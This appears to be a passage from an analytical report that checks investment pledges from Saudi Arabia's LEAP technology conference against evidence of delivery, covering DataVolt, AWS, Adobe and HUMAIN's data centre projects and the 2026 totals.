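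One laptop on display shows that workers can assemble a product at the site, but it is little evidence of regular output. This report therefore lists the factory's delivery status as "under construction", with full production due this month. If Lenovo meets that date, it will also meet the 2026 target it set before the LEAP announcement.

Alat paid its $2 billion in full before LEAP 2025 opened, which makes this the best-documented payment in the edition. The payment can't be used to estimate the factory's cost, because Alat would have paid the same amount whether the factory cost $200 million or $2 billion to build.

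### The smaller pledges

MCIT gave no completion dates for the Salesforce, Tencent Cloud and SambaNova projects or for the KKR and Gulf Data Hub data centres. The announcements alone don't show how far any of these projects has progressed, and without deadlines it's hard to call any of them late. Databricks has until early 2030 to spend its $300 million.

Tencent's cloud region should be the easiest of these announcements to check. SambaNova's "advanced AI infrastructure" could range from a few racks in another company's building to its own data centre.

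### DataVolt

DataVolt, a Riyadh data centre developer, has announced large projects at three editions of LEAP in a row.

- March 2024: It pledged $5 billion for data centres of more than 300 MW.
- February 2025: It pledged $5 billion, with NEOM, for a 1.5-gigawatt (1,500 MW) campus at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial zone on the Red Sea. The opening date was 2028.
- LEAP 2026: HUMAIN and DataVolt said that they would jointly develop 100 MW of the site's first phase, which has a planned capacity of 360 MW. Construction was under way, and they expected the first 100 MW to be available in 2028, according to Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 was about more than AI* (2026).

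The $5 billion announced in 2025 was probably for only the first phase of DataVolt's campus, which is 360 MW of the full 1,500 MW. For that phase, it comes to about $14 million per MW, close to the figures for Alfanar's project, announced on the same day (about $16 million), and DataVolt's own 2024 plan (at most $17 million). For the whole campus, it would be only about $3.3 million per MW, which is too little. Semafor also reported in 2025 that DataVolt would fund the first phase. The remaining 1,140 MW would need several times as much money.

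The two pledges look very similar. DataVolt promised $5 billion in both years, and a first phase of 360 MW matches the "more than 300 MW" of 2024. The simplest explanation is that the company announced a plan in 2024 and found a site for it by 2025. They could also be two separate projects of about the same size, and Cabral, MEED and Semafor all covered the NEOM deal without mentioning the earlier pledge.

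If it was the same project, MCIT may have counted it twice, which would make the ministry's total for the first four editions $5 billion too high. DataVolt announced the NEOM deal on the Monday, so this could have happened only if the $14.9 billion included the later days, which seems likely.

The Oxagon project is under construction. The 2028 date has not changed, but the capacity due by then has fallen. In 2025 Semafor understood that the first phase would be operating by 2028, and Cabral gave the same date for the whole campus. DataVolt and HUMAIN now promise 100 MW, which is 28% of the first phase and less than 7% of the campus. HUMAIN's involvement may also change who pays, since DataVolt had planned to fund the first phase itself.

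## 2026: the postponed edition and the evidence on delivery

LEAP 2026 was scheduled for April, but on 19 March Arab News' *Saudi tech event LEAP rescheduled for late August amid Iran war* (2026) reported that the organisers had moved it to 31 August–3 September. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel was disrupting travel and large events across the region, and Formula 1 had cancelled its April races in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia.

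Tahaluf's *LEAP 2026 to be held in Riyadh* did not mention the war. It attributed the new date to feedback from investors and technology companies, who had confirmed that early September was the "optimal window" for international participation. Both accounts can be true, since exhibitors who doubted they could reach Riyadh in April would prefer September. But only the press account explains why the organisers moved a large event a few weeks before it was due to open.

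Informa, Tahaluf's majority owner, was more open with its investors. On 12 March, a week before the change, its managers said LEAP was still under review, according to MarketBeat's *Informa H2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). MarketBeat also noted that Informa had an option to postpone it. In its half-year results on 30 July, Informa (2026) said it had moved more than 15 Middle East event brands into the second half of the year. This contributed to a 5.3% fall in adjusted operating profit, to £548.3 million, but Informa kept its full-year growth target.

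In the meantime the organisers held LEAP East in Hong Kong from 8 to 10 July, with the city's innovation and technology bureau. It had 450 exhibitors and more than 600 investors. MCIT gave no investment total for it. Hong Kong will host the Asian edition for the next three years. The sixth Riyadh edition is due on 12–15 April 2027, seven months after the fifth, so companies will have less time than usual to prepare new projects before the minister announces the next investment total.

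### The 2026 total

On 31 August MCIT announced "launches, investments, and partnerships" worth more than $15 billion. This category is broader than the "investments and projects" of 2025, because a partnership or product launch need not involve investment. International coverage mostly repeated the figure. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia announces over 15 bln USD in tech investments* (2026), for example, attributed it to the Saudi Press Agency and added no breakdown. Hancock (2026) more carefully called the money "planned" in *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15 billion tech deals*.

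MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026) put the second day's announcements at around $2.5 billion, and Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 was about more than AI. Here's what unfolded* (2026) reported another $857 million on the third day. Added to the first day's figure, these would make more than $18.3 billion. But MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026) gave a four-day total slightly lower than the first day's.

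The minister's opening figure probably covered the whole week, as it seems to have done in 2025. Al-Eqtisadiah ran it that day under a headline about $15 billion of investments "expected" at the conference. The period covered doesn't explain why "more than" $15 billion became "nearly" $15 billion, but a small correction would have been enough if the opening figure was only just above $15 billion. The closing figure leaves it unclear whether the 2026 total exceeded 2025's $14.9 billion.

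MCIT put a price on four projects in its closing statement. The last row below is the remainder.

| Who announced it | Sum | Share of $15 billion | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | more than $5.3 billion | 35% | Its Saudi cloud region |
| Adobe, the design software company | more than $4 billion | 27% | Free software for residents, and an image-generation model |
| Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) | $1.2 billion | 8% | Expanding its data centres to 192 MW |
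| NHC Innovation | $800 million | 5% | Data centres at Khuzam Digital Valley |
| Others | up to $3.7 billion | 25% | Not priced in the statement |

### Money announced before

AWS had already announced the same region, at the same price, at LEAP 2024, where it made up 45% of the first-day total. Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* (2026) noted the earlier date but did not address whether MCIT had counted the money again. Disrupts' *The $15bn is confirmed. Several of its biggest parts are not new* (2026) argued that the AWS, Adobe and xAI parts of the total all needed re-dating.

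The closing statement is strong evidence that MCIT counted the $5.3 billion twice, since it lists the AWS region as one of the major investments in an edition worth nearly $15 billion. No published source proves this, because the ministry has not released a breakdown of the total.

The amounts also make it very likely that MCIT counted at least one old AWS commitment in its 2026 total. AWS presented two large ones that year, both old: the region, and the AI Zone with HUMAIN, worth more than $5 billion, which Amazon had announced in 2025. Without either, Adobe's commitment and the announcements from the second and third days come to about $7.4 billion, roughly half the total, and deals without a published price would have to make up the other half. If MCIT counted the region but not the AI Zone, the rest of the total was at most $9.7 billion.

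If the total covers the week, it can't include both the region and the zone in full, because those two, Adobe and the second and third days add up to about $17.7 billion. If it covers only the first day, both would fit, but Amazon would already have announced more than $10 billion of it.

### Adobe, MIS and NHC

Adobe's $4 billion pledge is the most unusual of the four. According to MCIT, more than 27 million citizens and residents aged 13 or older will get two Adobe products free for 12 months, with access due by the end of 2026. That works out to about $148 per person, or $12 a month, which is close to what a subscription might cost. The $4 billion is probably a retail price multiplied by the number of people eligible.

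If so, the figure is a poor guide to what Adobe will spend, because an additional user costs a software company much less than the retail price and many of those eligible won't sign up. The commitment also includes an image-generation model designed with HUMAIN, but MCIT didn't give the model's cost or say whether the Saudi state was paying Adobe for any of this.

Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 5 opens as Saudi Arabia's digital economy grows to $199 billion* described the same $4 billion as a contribution to the creative economy "over the past 12 months", whereas MCIT's version refers to the next 12 months. MCIT's version is more credible because the ministry is a party to the agreement and stated its terms, but the discrepancy shows how loosely people at the event used the number.

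The two Saudi data centre projects are more conventional. MIS's $1.2 billion project would bring its total capacity to 192 MW. MCIT put the value of the project by NHC Innovation, part of the state-owned National Housing Company, at $880 million on the second day and $800 million at the close. Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 brings billions in Saudi tech investment* (2026) gives the original sum as SAR 3.3 billion, which is $880 million at the official exchange rate, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. NHC Innovation will build in phases and aims for 65 MW by 2033. It has named NAVER Innovation and the cloud company BytePlus as its first customers.

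The second day's announcements also included a $300 million investment outside Saudi Arabia. Vision Invest, a Saudi company, and Africa Finance Corporation are leading the investment in WIOCC, which builds digital infrastructure in Africa. MCIT presented it as Saudi investment abroad but included it in the day's total, under a headline about expanding Saudi data centre capacity.

### What was already running

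HUMAIN took part in most of the large AI announcements in 2026, and two of its systems were already serving customers.

One is a computing cluster that HUMAIN built with the chipmaker AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco. The companies announced that it was live, but accounts of the launch don't give its capacity. Fast Company Middle East's opening-day article called it AMD's largest inference cluster outside the United States. The other is a cloud service that uses Nvidia chips. It had 1.1 MW of capacity in operation, and customers were using more than 90% of that capacity.

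| Project | Running in September 2026 | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN | yes, capacity not given | up to 250 MW more, starting in 2027 |
| HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud | 1.1 MW | 35.1 MW by 2027 |
| AWS and HUMAIN AI Zone | none reported | up to 50 MW by 2028 |
| HUMAIN and DataVolt at Oxagon | none, construction under way | 100 MW in 2028 |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | none reported | 50 MW at first, later 500 MW |
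| Together AI and HUMAIN | none reported | 250 MW |

The plans total about 1,185 MW, while the only operating capacity with a published figure is 1.1 MW. The real gap is proportionally smaller because the 1.1 MW excludes the AMD cluster, and some of the plans may overlap. The Nvidia cloud's high usage is a good sign, but 1.1 MW is easy to fill. HUMAIN will need about 32 times as much customer demand to fill the capacity it plans for 2027.

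Together AI, an American cloud company, expects its data centre to bring in more than $5 billion of revenue in its first full year, according to Hancock. That figure is a sales forecast, not an investment commitment. Neither Hancock nor Fast Company Middle East gave an opening date for the Together AI or xAI sites, so it will be hard to tell whether either is late.

The 250 MW and 500 MW plans are also hard to reconcile with the $15 billion. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the engineering and construction contract for a HUMAIN site at $1 billion, or $10 million per MW. At that rate, Together AI's 250 MW would cost $2.5 billion to build and xAI's 500 MW would cost $5 billion, excluding chips. Adding AWS's region and Adobe's commitment would bring these four projects alone to more than $16 billion. MCIT must have left out at least part of this, so the $15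 billion total may overstate some pledges and omit others.

HUMAIN was still arranging customers and money after the conference:

- 9 September: HUMAIN was preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions in new capital while the kingdom reined in its spending, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. She thought that finding customers and deciding which projects to build first could prove difficult.
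- 16 October: MEED reported that HUMAIN had invited bids for the 100 MW site in Riyadh. The contract has an option to expand the site to 200 MW.
- 22 October: The cloud company Nebius became the first customer for HUMAIN's campus at NEOM, as Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported. On the same day, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of the new capacity was for an American customer, which it did not name.
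- 9 November: HUMAIN signed $667 million of financing deals with Infra, the state's infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

The customers are encouraging, because a company with a signed customer has a stronger reason to finish a building and can borrow for it more easily. The $667 million in financing is small compared with HUMAIN's plans. At MEED's estimate of $10 million per MW, it would pay for about 67 MW of buildings and no chips. The money also comes from another state body, so it doesn't show that private investors are ready to pay for HUMAIN's expansion.

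At Oxagon, at least, construction has begun. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) confirmed in early September that the two companies had started on the first 100 MW.

### Comparing the pledges with national figures

National statistics could be used to check the pledges without relying on the companies' own announcements. The most useful would be foreign direct investment in information and communications, installed data centre capacity, and total spending on data centres. MCIT did not compare the pledges with any of these figures in its statements about LEAP 2026.

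The organisers prefer to cite the size of the digital economy, which MCIT says has grown by 69% since the first LEAP, from $118 billion to $199 billion. Tahaluf's announcement of the new dates gave a figure of $139 billion, which it described as 16% of GDP. That would imply a Saudi economy of about $870 billion, when it is well over $1 trillion. Al Majalla gave almost the same figure, $139.2 billion, for the technology sector, so Tahaluf may have used the sector's figure for the digital economy by mistake. Neither figure measures investment, and the digital economy could grow through more online shopping without any new data centres.

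The technology consultancy Noqta put Saudi data centre investment since 2016 at more than SR16 billion (about $4.26 billion) in *LEAP 2026 Opens in Riyadh on August 31* (2026). It credited Arab News for the article as a whole but didn't say who had compiled the figure, when, or whose spending it covered.

The SR16 billion is less than the planned cost of the AWS region alone, and the cloud and data centre pledges of 2023 and 2024 came to more than $14 billion. If the figure is current and covers every company, most of the pledged money remains unspent. But it might leave out foreign cloud companies, count buildings without the servers inside them, or be several years old. Without an official source, it can't support a conclusion about delivery.

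Even a well-documented figure for foreign direct investment would be an imperfect measure of delivery on LEAP announcements. These statistics record money that foreign owners put into a Saudi business, and count it when it arrives, which for a cloud region may be years after the announcement. They leave out DataVolt, MIS and HUMAIN because these companies are Saudi. They also leave out money that a foreign company borrows from Saudi banks, even though it can pay for construction too. Statisticians may classify a data centre as construction or real estate rather than information and communications. Conversely, a foreign purchase of a Saudi software company would raise the figure without delivering anything promised at LEAP.

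Installed capacity avoids the ownership problem but can lag even further behind. Microsoft had finished building at three sites in December 2024, but a count of data centres in service would still not have included them almost two years later. Capacity can also rise for reasons unrelated to LEAP. In January 2026 the Saudi Data and AI Authority broke ground on Hexagon, a government data centre in Riyadh with a planned capacity of 480 MW. If it opens on schedule, it will add more to national capacity than the AWS zone, the first 100 MW at Oxagon and all of MIS's data centres combined.

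For these reasons, a national figure wouldn't prove whether companies had kept their promises, even if it were high or well below the LEAP totals. Over several years, though, tens of billions of dollars of real construction should begin to appear in the statistics. If it didn't, timing alone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

### The debate about delivery

LEAP itself appears to have received little published scrutiny. Middle East AI News questioned what went into the first total in 2022, and Disrupts did the same for the fifth, but neither traced what became of an earlier edition's pledges. Hancock's doubts concerned HUMAIN's finances, not the conference. Most reporters covered each edition as it happened and left the follow-up to trade publications that track single projects.

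MCIT has not directly answered the question of delivery either. The minister came closest in his opening speech, when he said that Saudi Arabia had become a global model for turning "commitments into tangible achievements". MCIT published this claim without listing completed projects or saying how much money had been spent. On the third day, Annabelle Mander, the Tahaluf executive who helped to create LEAP, made a more modest claim, describing it as the place "where ambition turns into commitment", a stage that comes before spending.

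*What stood out at LEAP 2026* (Al Jaafari, 2026), a column for the start-up website Wamda, makes the best argument that delivery is improving. Abdullah Al Jaafari runs Resquad AI, which had a stand at the event, so he is not a disinterested observer. He wrote that "the MoU era is giving way to the commissioning era", meaning that working facilities were replacing memorandums of understanding. As evidence he cited the AMD cluster, the opening dates of the AWS and Microsoft regions, and a HUMAIN computer due on sale on 20 September.

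Only the first of these was working when Al Jaafari wrote. The two cloud regions were still promises, although much firmer ones than in 2023 or 2024. LEAP announcements had included dates before, since AWS had promised in 2024 to open its region in 2026. But Al Jaafari is right that the regions are more than another round of announcements. They are large projects from earlier editions that are close to serving customers, and a skeptic in 2024 could reasonably have doubted that they would reach this stage.

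His argument works less well for the new pledges. The xAI and Together AI plans are much larger than anything HUMAIN was running in September, and HUMAIN was still inviting bids for a 100 MW building in October. Al Jaafari himself thought people might be a tighter constraint than equipment. He wrote that visitors to his stand asked where to find engineers, not chips.
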